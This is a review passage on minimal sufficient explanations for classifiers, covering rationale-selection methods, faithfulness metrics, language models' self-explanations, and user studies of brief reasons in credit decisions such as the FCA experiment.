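Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, define a sufficient input subset as a minimal set of features that keeps the model's confidence above a chosen threshold when all the others are masked. They mask a feature by replacing it with its average value in the data. Their definition is almost the same as that of SEV-plus with an average case as the reference, but a text has too many words for a program to try every combination.

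Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities that the review "Cold soup, rude waiter" is negative, and the threshold is 0.85. "Waiter" never makes a difference, and "soup" matters only alongside "cold".

| Words left visible | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| cold, soup, rude, waiter | 0.97 |
| cold, soup, rude | 0.97 |
| cold, rude | 0.93 |
| rude | 0.89 |
| cold, soup | 0.88 |
| cold | 0.60 |
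| none | 0.50 |

The method first masks every word, always choosing the one whose loss lowers the probability least:

1. Masking "waiter" costs nothing, so it goes first.
2. Masking "soup" leaves 0.93, which is better than losing "cold" (0.89) or "rude" (0.88).
3. "Cold" goes next, leaving 0.89, and "rude" goes last.
4. The method then restores the words in reverse order until the probability reaches 0.85. "Rude" is enough alone.

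The method then sets "rude" aside and repeats the search on the other three words, which gives "cold soup". Only "waiter" remains, and it isn't enough on its own, so the search ends with two separate reasons for the same prediction. The method masks every word before restoring any because the probability can dip below the threshold and recover as it masks more words. Stopping at the first dip could leave a needlessly long explanation.

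Neither reason contains a redundant word, but like SEV-plus, the method tests only one replacement for each hidden word. Finding one set takes about 10,600 model runs for a 145-word review and about 525,000 for a 1,024-pixel image. The method returns nothing if the model would make the same decision about the average input, so a lender that would refuse its average applicant couldn't use it to explain any refusal.

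Carter and colleagues tested the method on a neural network that rated beers from written reviews. The same number of words from the top of LIME's ranking often failed to reach the threshold, and so did the sentences that human readers had marked as describing the aroma. The network was basing many of its ratings on other parts of the review.

### Training a model to choose the words

A trained selector avoids the long search. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together. One selects words from a review, and the other predicts the rating from those words alone. Nobody shows the selector which words to pick. Training minimizes the average of this cost:

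cost = squared prediction error + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (places where the selection starts or stops)

The λ₁ term keeps the selection short, and the λ₂ term favors whole phrases over scattered words. On beer reviews, the selector kept 14% of the words to predict the appearance rating, and 96.3% of those words came from sentences that people had marked as about appearance. An attention model, which gives each word a weight, reached 80.6%. For palate, the selector reached only 80.2%.

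*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) introduced L2X, which applies the idea to a model that already exists. Its selector picks a fixed number of features, and a second network learns to reproduce the existing model's output from them. After training, producing an explanation takes a single pass through the selector. L2X picked ten words from each film review in a set averaging 231 words per review. When all the other words were blanked out, the existing model gave the same label as before over 90% of the time. People who saw only the ten words agreed with the model's label 84.4% of the time.

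### How the choice of words can give away the answer

An explanation from a trained selector looks faithful by construction, because the predictor receives nothing except the selected words. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) took this view in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. But the choice of words is itself information. Suppose every review contains both "the" and "and", and the selector may pass on one word. The two networks could settle on a code:

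| Review | Selected word | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The soup was cold and the waiter was rude | the | Negative |
| The soup was hot and the waiter was kind | and | Positive |

The selector classifies the whole review, and the predictor only has to learn to predict "negative" when given the word "the". Both predictions are right, but "the" doesn't explain why the review was classified as negative.

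Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) that joint training can favor such codes. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels, the best solution under a length penalty selects at most one feature per case. To detect a code, they train a separate predictor, EVAL-X, on inputs where each feature is hidden or shown by coin flip. Random choices can't carry a code, so EVAL-X has to learn what the visible features reveal about the label, and it could only guess if shown just the word "the".

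"Have We Learned to Explain?" tests this on images of handwritten digits, where guessing is right about one time in ten. INVASE is another method that trains the selector and predictor together. The paper's own fix, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random selections so that it can't learn to read the answer from which pixels the selector chose.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
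|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel per image | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X identified the digit from one pixel because the pixel's position revealed the digit. In a set of chest X-rays, about half showed an enlarged heart, and L2X's accuracy on the set fell from 75% to 54% under EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked explanations from four methods for 50 of the X-rays. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, compared with 3.57 for L2X.

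A selector can also leave out a feature that determines which others matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain, where a blood test for heart damage may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. If the selector gives the predictor the scan but not the blood test, the predictor can infer the test result from that choice, even though the test never appears in the explanation. In artificial data with a feature of this kind, L2X included the feature in 24% to 62% of cases and REAL-X included it in all of them.

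A single pixel is an extreme setting, and a code can't easily explain L2X's result on film reviews, because the model that confirmed the labels had never trained with the selector and so couldn't have learned one. A lender that uses a trained selector should run the same kind of check, using a model trained separately from the selector.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures of whether the chosen words influenced a prediction. For the class that the model predicted:

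- comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence without the chosen words
- sufficiency = confidence on the full text − confidence on the chosen words alone

High comprehensiveness is good, because removing the reason should hurt. *Low* sufficiency is good, despite the name, because keeping only the reason should cost little. For the restaurant review, the earlier probabilities give:

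| Chosen words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| rude | 0.97 − 0.88 = 0.09 | 0.97 − 0.89 = 0.08 |
| cold, soup | 0.97 − 0.89 = 0.08 | 0.97 − 0.88 = 0.09 |
| cold, rude | 0.97 − 0.50 = 0.47 | 0.97 − 0.93 = 0.04 |
| waiter | 0.97 − 0.97 = 0.00 | 0.97 − 0.50 = 0.47 |

"Rude" is the shortest sufficient reason, but it scores poorly on comprehensiveness because "cold soup" would be enough for the same decision without it. A low score can therefore reflect redundant evidence in the text rather than a false explanation. Methods that aim for high comprehensiveness tend to choose longer explanations than methods that aim only for sufficiency.

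ERASER covers seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label. For methods that rank words, DeYoung and colleagues average each measure over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They also score random rankings for comparison, because the scores depend heavily on the model. On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.19, compared with 0.06 for random rankings. Its sufficiency was 0.09, compared with 0.33 for random rankings. On yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, LIME's comprehensiveness was only 0.03, compared with zero for random rankings.

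In the film reviews, attention weights agreed more closely than LIME with the words people had marked. LIME's explanations were more comprehensive, meaning that removing the words it chose lowered the model's confidence more.

### Are the masked inputs fair tests?

When confidence falls after masking, the model may have lost evidence or may be responding erratically to a strange input. Anchors has a similar problem when it generates unrealistic applicants, but a text full of mask symbols is much less realistic. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that this problem affects both explanations and the measures used to judge them, because a model trained on such inputs might have responded differently.

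One repair is to train a new model on the masked inputs and measure its accuracy. But Jethani and colleagues point out that if the choice of features encodes the label, the new model can learn that code. EVAL-X avoids this by hiding features at random during training. However, the test then measures how well the chosen words predict the label for a different model from the one that made the decision. Training EVAL-X on the original model's predictions would narrow the gap, but EVAL-X would still only approximate that model.

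*Noiser* (2025) uses softer versions of the two measures, which hide part of each word's numerical representation in proportion to its importance instead of deleting whole words. This takes the full ranking into account, but a half-hidden word is not a normal input either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still replaces whole words with mask symbols, and compares different kinds of explanation at equal length so that none has an advantage from choosing more words.

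### Pixels that mean nothing to people

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, applied the masking method to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and birds. They kept the 5% of pixels that the method masked last, about 51 per photograph, and blacked out the rest. These are the results for one type of network:

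| Who classified the images, and what they saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Network trained on full photographs, shown full photographs | 95.2% |
| Same network, shown the chosen 5% of pixels | 94.8% |
| Same network, shown a random 5% | 10.1% |
| New network trained and tested on the chosen 5% | 95.0% |
| New network trained and tested on a random 5% | 51.3% |
| Four people, shown the chosen 5% | 19.2% |

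People were right on about 94% of the full photographs. The chosen pixels looked like scattered dots to them, but the network made the same predictions from those pixels alone, usually with slightly more confidence than on the full photographs.

Carter and colleagues conclude from the new network's 95% accuracy that the dots contain real statistical patterns. The objection about codes applies here too, because the original network's response to the whole photograph determined which pixels survived, so their positions could have revealed the class. Random pixels give better evidence because their positions reveal nothing about the class. A network given only random pixels was still right five times as often as chance, so scattered pixels do contain useful information, though perhaps much less than the 95% suggests.

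On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, a network needed only about 9% of the pixels on average to reach 90% confidence. Many of these pixels were near the borders. For a picture of a pizza, they traced the plate and the table behind it, so the network could confidently classify the picture as a pizza without using any pixels from the pizza itself. It may still have used the pizza when given the whole picture, since other sets of pixels may also have been enough.

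A list of such pixels is a short and accurate account of what is enough for the model to make its decision, but nobody would accept it as a reason. The fault lies in the model, and an explanation method that favored sensible-looking regions would hide it. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) aims for explanations that are faithful and also match the evidence people mark. An explanation can do both only when the model relies on roughly the same evidence as a person would. Carter and colleagues see a partial remedy in averaging several networks, or in randomly dropping pixels during training and use, since these made the sufficient sets larger.

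### Asking a language model which words mattered

A user can ask a large language model which parts of the input decided its answer. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) asked GPT-4 and Gemini to quote their evidence on five datasets and compared the quotations with passages that people had marked, with encouraging results. But a quotation can support an answer that the model reached another way. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) gives the example of a model that recalls a drug interaction from its training and then cites a document that happens to confirm it.

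*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) tested whether the words a model names as its reason affect its prediction. Two versions of Tulu-2, an open model based on Llama 2, classified short texts and then named the most important word in each. The researchers blanked out that word and asked the model to classify the text again in a new session. Across three tasks, the prediction changed only 12% to 25% of the time.

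These figures look worse than they are, because many predictions don't depend on any one word. To find the largest effect that blanking out a single word could have, Doi and colleagues blanked out each word in turn and kept the most influential one.

| Model, on the sentiment of short posts | Word the model named | Most influential word |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2, 7 billion parameters | 12% changed | 34% changed |
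| Tulu-2, 13 billion parameters | 13% changed | 30% changed |

The models therefore named a decisive word in fewer than half of the cases that had one. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) cites a 2024 study with a similar result, in which methods that compute each word's importance were more faithful than the models' own explanations.

Doi and colleagues then trained the models on 50,000 explanations built from the most influential words. On new posts, the share of predictions that changed rose from 12% to 30% for the smaller model and from 14% to 26% for the larger one, but on news topics the smaller model got worse. Better explanations don't show that a model is reporting on its own processing. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary training on self-reports led models to rely on signals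 that merely correlated with what they were reporting on. Training on cases where the researchers had altered the models' internal values made the reports more accurate, especially on unfamiliar data.

Larger models do better on a related task. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models, from 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters, classify a text and then edit it as little as possible to reverse their own prediction. The same model then classified the edited text to test whether the prediction had changed. The success rate was about 12 percentage points higher with each doubling in model size. When the researchers asked a model to identify its key evidence before editing, the edits matched the evidence people had marked more closely but reversed the prediction less often.

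A model can succeed at this task without finding the few decisive words, because a heavier edit is more likely to work. Kalyvas and colleagues found that the edited texts stayed close to the originals, but they didn't check whether smaller edits would have been enough. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found a trade-off between edits that reverse the prediction and edits that are minimal. By default, models tended to make changes so large that success was trivial. Even explicit instructions to predict their own response to the edited text did not help much.

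Tests that delete or edit words also face particular problems with language models. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), the same model can answer the same input differently on different runs, removing a comma can change the answer, and asking for an explanation may affect the decision. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that removing a single word could take a model from always right to always wrong on a problem, even though a person could solve it without that word. Such a word is decisive in the same sense as the dots in the photographs, so giving it as the reason would be faithful but baffling.

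*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures whether a model's explanation of one answer helps other models predict that model's answers to similar inputs, which requires no deletion. The explanations raised prediction accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, and the best ones corrected about a third of the predictions that had been wrong without them. Larger Qwen 3 models gave better explanations, but there was no clear trend among the proprietary models, so greater size may stop helping once a model is moderately capable.

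## What experiments with people show about short explanations

When researchers test explanations on people, they often ask them to predict a model's next output, but readers also use short reasons for other tasks. A loan officer who relies on a model needs to notice when it is wrong. A refused applicant may want to contest the decision, or to change her situation so that her next application succeeds. An explanation can help with one of these tasks and hinder another, so a good result on predictions is weak evidence that the applicant could use her refusal notice.

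### Predicting what the model will do next

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students looked at ten of a model's predictions without explanations, then tried to predict its output for ten new people. They tried again after seeing one explanation, and again after two. Each student got anchors for one dataset and LIME's weights for the other. The researchers asked them to answer only if they were very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know".

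| Model and explanations | Correct, when students answered | Questions answered | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, none | 55% | 80% | 30 |
| Income, one from LIME | 68% | 89% | 29 |
| Income, one anchor | 100% | 43% | 13 |
| Income, two from LIME | 90% | 79% | 38 |
| Income, two anchors | 87% | 62% | 11 |
| Rearrest, none | 83% | 64% | 36 |
| Rearrest, one from LIME | 98% | 55% | 25 |
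| Rearrest, one anchor | 98% | 25% | 14 |
| Rearrest, two from LIME | 73% | 63% | 24 |
| Rearrest, two anchors | 96% | 45% | 19 |

Students were faster with anchors every time. They also declined to answer more often, since a rule shows which people it covers. Whether they predicted better depends on how much a wrong answer matters. After one explanation of the income model, students with an anchor got 43% of all the questions right and none wrong, while students with LIME got about 61% right and 28% wrong. After two explanations, both groups got about 8% wrong, and the LIME group got more right (71% against 54%). On rearrests, students with two anchors got 2% wrong and students with two LIME explanations got 17% wrong, with a similar share right.

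The anchors had one to five conditions and the LIME explanations had at most five terms, so the study compares rules with weights and does not test the effect of length. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) suggests why weights are slower. Undergraduates thought aloud while they predicted a model's output. Some estimated the sums in their heads, and others skipped the multiplication and judged from the pictures of the values.

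Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, recruited 1,250 people online to estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and people either saw its formula or didn't. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted prices. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, and people who saw the eight-feature formula were worst. A second experiment with 750 people and lower apartment prices gave the same result. This is good evidence that a short formula is easier to simulate than a long one, although both formulas described the whole model rather than a single decision.

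In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people sets of if-then rules about aliens with food preferences and illnesses. They invented the aliens so that nobody could draw on outside knowledge. People had to predict the system's recommendation, check a recommendation against the rules, or work out whether changing one observation would alter the answer. The rules varied in length (the number of lines and the number of terms per line), in how often terms were repeated, and in how many new concepts they introduced. New concepts affected performance more than repeated terms did, in all three tasks and for both food and medicine.

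In an earlier version of the study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), each step up in length added three to four seconds to the response time and made people slightly less satisfied, but had much less effect on accuracy. Giving a new concept its own name and definition added 12 to 15 seconds compared with spelling it out inside the rule, although the researchers had expected named concepts to be easier to follow.

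A rule can therefore be harder to read than its number of conditions suggests. The rule about 700 FICO borrowers has only two conditions, but most borrowers would have to look up both "external risk estimate" and "revolving burden". Length may matter less for summary-explanations than it did for Lage's participants, who had to find the relevant line in a set of rules, because a summary-explanation is a single rule that already applies to its reader.

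An explanation can also be too short. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022) showed people between 10% and 50% of the words in a review and asked them to judge its sentiment. Some groups saw words a model had selected, and others saw random words. When the selections were very short, people did no better with them than with random words.

### Noticing when the model is wrong

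*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) treats the ability to predict a model's output as a minimal requirement that doesn't guarantee better decisions with the model's help. In the first apartment experiment, for example, the last two apartments had one bedroom but two or three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so it priced them much too high. For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. This comparison pools the two formulas, so it shows the effect of seeing a formula, not the effect of its length.

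The likely cause is information overload. In a later experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed some people a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between those who saw a formula and those who didn't essentially disappeared. People who saw a formula were also better at correcting the model when they had written down their own estimate before seeing the model. Both changes direct attention to the case itself, which a shorter explanation doesn't necessarily do.

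*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) used simulated users to work out which properties of an explanation matter for which task. Sparse explanations were best for predicting the model's output under time pressure. Without time pressure, more faithful explanations did equally well at this task. They were also best for finding forbidden features, such as race, which fits the earlier worry that a short list can leave out the feature an auditor is looking for.

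### Contesting a refusal

The largest experiment on credit explanations comes from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine they had applied for a credit card. Each participant saw five applicants' profiles with the lender's decisions and explanations, and chose whether to accept or challenge each decision. The researchers warned participants that the algorithm could make errors and paid them for correct answers.

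Two of the decisions were correct. The other three were wrongful refusals:

- The lender had used wrong data, recording a debt collection account that the applicant didn't have.
- The algorithm had refused someone because of one debt collection account, ignoring an income of £180,000 and low use of credit.
- The algorithm had ignored another applicant's income of £280,000.

Each person received one of four kinds of letter at random. One listed all six facts available to the algorithm, with averages for past applicants, but didn't show which facts mattered. Another listed only the facts the algorithm had used, how much each one mattered and in which direction. For the first two wrongful refusals, the algorithm had used only one fact. The third kind of letter added averages and sources to this list, and the fourth also stated the rule behind the decision. The table gives the approximate share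 of people who challenged each wrongful refusal.

| Letter | Wrong data | One fact outweighed the rest | Income ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six available facts | 92% | 77% | 51% |
| Only the facts used | 95% | 71% | 40% |
| Facts used, with averages and sources | 95% | 71% | 36% |
| The same, with the rule | 93% | 59% | 31% |

The shorter lists helped people slightly when the data was wrong, perhaps because the false entry was easier to spot. But they made people less likely to challenge the algorithm's reasoning, and stating the rule made them less likely still. According to the letters in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), the rule in the second case had one condition: the lender rejects anyone with a debt collection account in the last 24 months. Stating this rule cut challenges from 71% to 59%. In the third case, the rule had four conditions, and stating it cut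 challenges from 36% to 31%. The cases differ in too many other ways to show that the shorter rule was more persuasive.

Belton and colleagues suggest that a rule leads people to check whether the lender followed it instead of asking whether it is a good rule. They acknowledge that this is speculative, but it fits the pattern. However, the study counted a refusal as wrong if it didn't match the researchers' own prediction of missed payments, so someone who read the rule and concluded that a recent debt collection is a fair reason to refuse a credit card was not obviously confused. The rule didn't change how many people accepted the correct refusal, but 93% already did, so that share could not have risen much.

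Giving applicants the information they need to contest a decision doesn't ensure that they will use it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) considers an applicant who believes that certain facts, such as a very high salary, justify approval. If an anchor shows that the model refuses people on other grounds, and enough people fit both descriptions, the applicant in theory has a basis for contesting the model's decisions. The applicant with £180,000 fitted both descriptions, but the people who could see the conflict most clearly were the least likely to object.

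These letters are the closest thing to a test of summary-explanations. Each rule came from the algorithm's decision tree, so the algorithm treated everyone who met a rule's conditions the same way. But the letters didn't include this fact or the number of past applicants the rule covered, and the readers had not been refused anything. None of the experiments described here tested a support figure or an SEV explanation on people who had received a real decision, and there appears to be no published user study of SEV. The prize for the Duke team's loan rules was based on expert judgement rather than an experiment.

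A support figure, such as "We refused all 700 people like you", might make a refusal sound even more settled, or it might prompt the reader to ask whether those 700 people really were like her. Adding that sentence to half of the FCA's letters would be an easy way to find out.

Lawyers and philosophers have raised a different problem: the one reason given may not be the one an applicant needs. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that the same counterfactual might let one person contest a decision and be useless to another. Giving everyone only the primary reason is therefore too limited. The legal experts in *The explanation dialogues* (2025) had a related complaint about LORE, a method that gives a rule and a suggested change. They disagreed about whether its explanations were helpful, but all found the presentation unclear, particularly about what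 would happen if some other circumstance changed.

### Do brief reasons make people accept wrong decisions?

The FCA experiment gives some support to the worry that a brief, confident reason makes people too accepting, as do studies of advice from AI systems. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), about 320 people made decisions using an AI's predictions, shown either alone or with explanations written by a language model. The explanations increased reliance on the predictions, but much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong, and people's accuracy didn't improve. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers.

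The effect of an explanation depends on the reader and the format. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) had people answer first, then let them switch to an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, people with no experience of AI switched to it 73% of the time after a text explanation. People with experience switched 37% of the time after a text explanation and 59% of the time after a bar chart.

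These studies mostly compare having an explanation with not having one, or one format with another. They don't show that short explanations are worse than long ones, and some evidence suggests the opposite. Lage and colleagues cite a 2015 study of decision aids for doctors, in which overly detailed explanations increased trust but led to over-reliance, while short or absent ones avoided over-reliance but lowered trust somewhat. In the apartment experiments, people followed the model with a visible two-feature formula no more closely than the model with eight hidden features. A third experiment, with 1,000 people, measured how far they moved their own estimates toward the model's and again found no meaningful difference.

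Brevity alone is therefore probably not the problem. The FCA's fourth letter was longer than its third, and the added statement made the refusal seem to follow from a settled policy. An experiment that varied length and certainty separately could test this.

### Why ratings are a poor guide

Many studies ask people which explanation they like, which is easier than measuring what they can do with it, but the two methods can give different results. In the FCA experiment, 62% of people who got all six facts said they had enough information, compared with about 78% of those who got the rule. The group with the rule was also slightly more confident about disagreeing with a wrong decision, but challenged fewer wrong decisions. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared useful explanations with "placebic" ones, which look like explanations but contain nothing helpful. The useful ones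 improved people's performance, but a survey alone might have suggested that both kinds were equally good, and no better than giving no explanation.

Readers also have trouble seeing what a short list omits. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) asked online workers to rate explanations of image labels, each showing the five concepts that contributed most. These five often accounted for 60–70% of the decision in sparse models but only a few percent in dense ones, yet the ratings were nearly the same. An applicant who reads four principal reasons for a refusal has a similar problem, because the notice doesn't show how much of the decision they explain.

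This reliance on impressions also appears in loan decisions. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people judged loan applications with different kinds of explanation. Twelve participants described the rules as useful and easy to understand, while counterfactuals tended to reduce people's understanding of the interface. One participant said a rule helped to check their own evaluation of the application. A loan officer might use a rule this way, but a refused applicant reads it to answer a different question.

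### Changing one's situation

In the FCA experiment, the letters that discouraged challenges were better at showing people what to change. When asked which change would most improve a refused applicant's chances, 67% of people with the full list of facts correctly chose having fewer debt collection accounts. With the other three letters, 83% to 85% did. This is unsurprising, since only those three showed how important each fact was. But a single score for "understanding" would be misleading, because a lender that wanted to give advice would choose a different letter from one that wanted applicants to find faults in its algorithm.

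A person can know the most important fact behind a decision and still not have a change they are willing to make. In a small pilot study, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) gave people 20 refused loan applications, each with two possible sets of changes, and asked which set was more acceptable. Neither the number of changes nor their overall size accounted well for people's choices. Participants also ranked the features differently. For example, one put credit score second in order of preference, and another put it last. The SEV can't reflect these differences because it counts every feature equally.

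People may prefer explanations with more than one change. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) describes a series of studies in which people rated explanations with two or three changed features much higher than those with one. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), Delaney and colleagues asked people to edit images that a model had misclassified, and compared their edits with those made by algorithms. People made larger, meaningful changes that brought the image closer to a typical member of the correct class, rather than looking for the smallest edit. This gives some support to comparing an applicant with a typical approved case, as the SEV does, but less to stopping at the fewest possible swaps. Editing an image takes little effort, though, and an applicant may feel differently about a change that takes years.

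People may also want to know which changes *won't* help. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) gives the example of Cora, whose bank refused her a loan of $14,318. A short message tells her that the bank would have refused even a loan of $1,397. A longer one adds that this is because she is 57. People preferred the longer kind. The added reason improves the advice and also gives Cora grounds to complain of age discrimination.

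The shortest advice can fail when a request was denied for several reasons. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examines explanations of denied requests, including requests for public benefits. An applicant who hears only one of three disqualifying reasons may fix it, reapply and be denied again, losing time and benefits. The paper recommends naming every reason, or at least saying that there is more than one. Language models read the explanations, and the cases were synthetic, so the paper doesn't show how often people would make this mistake.
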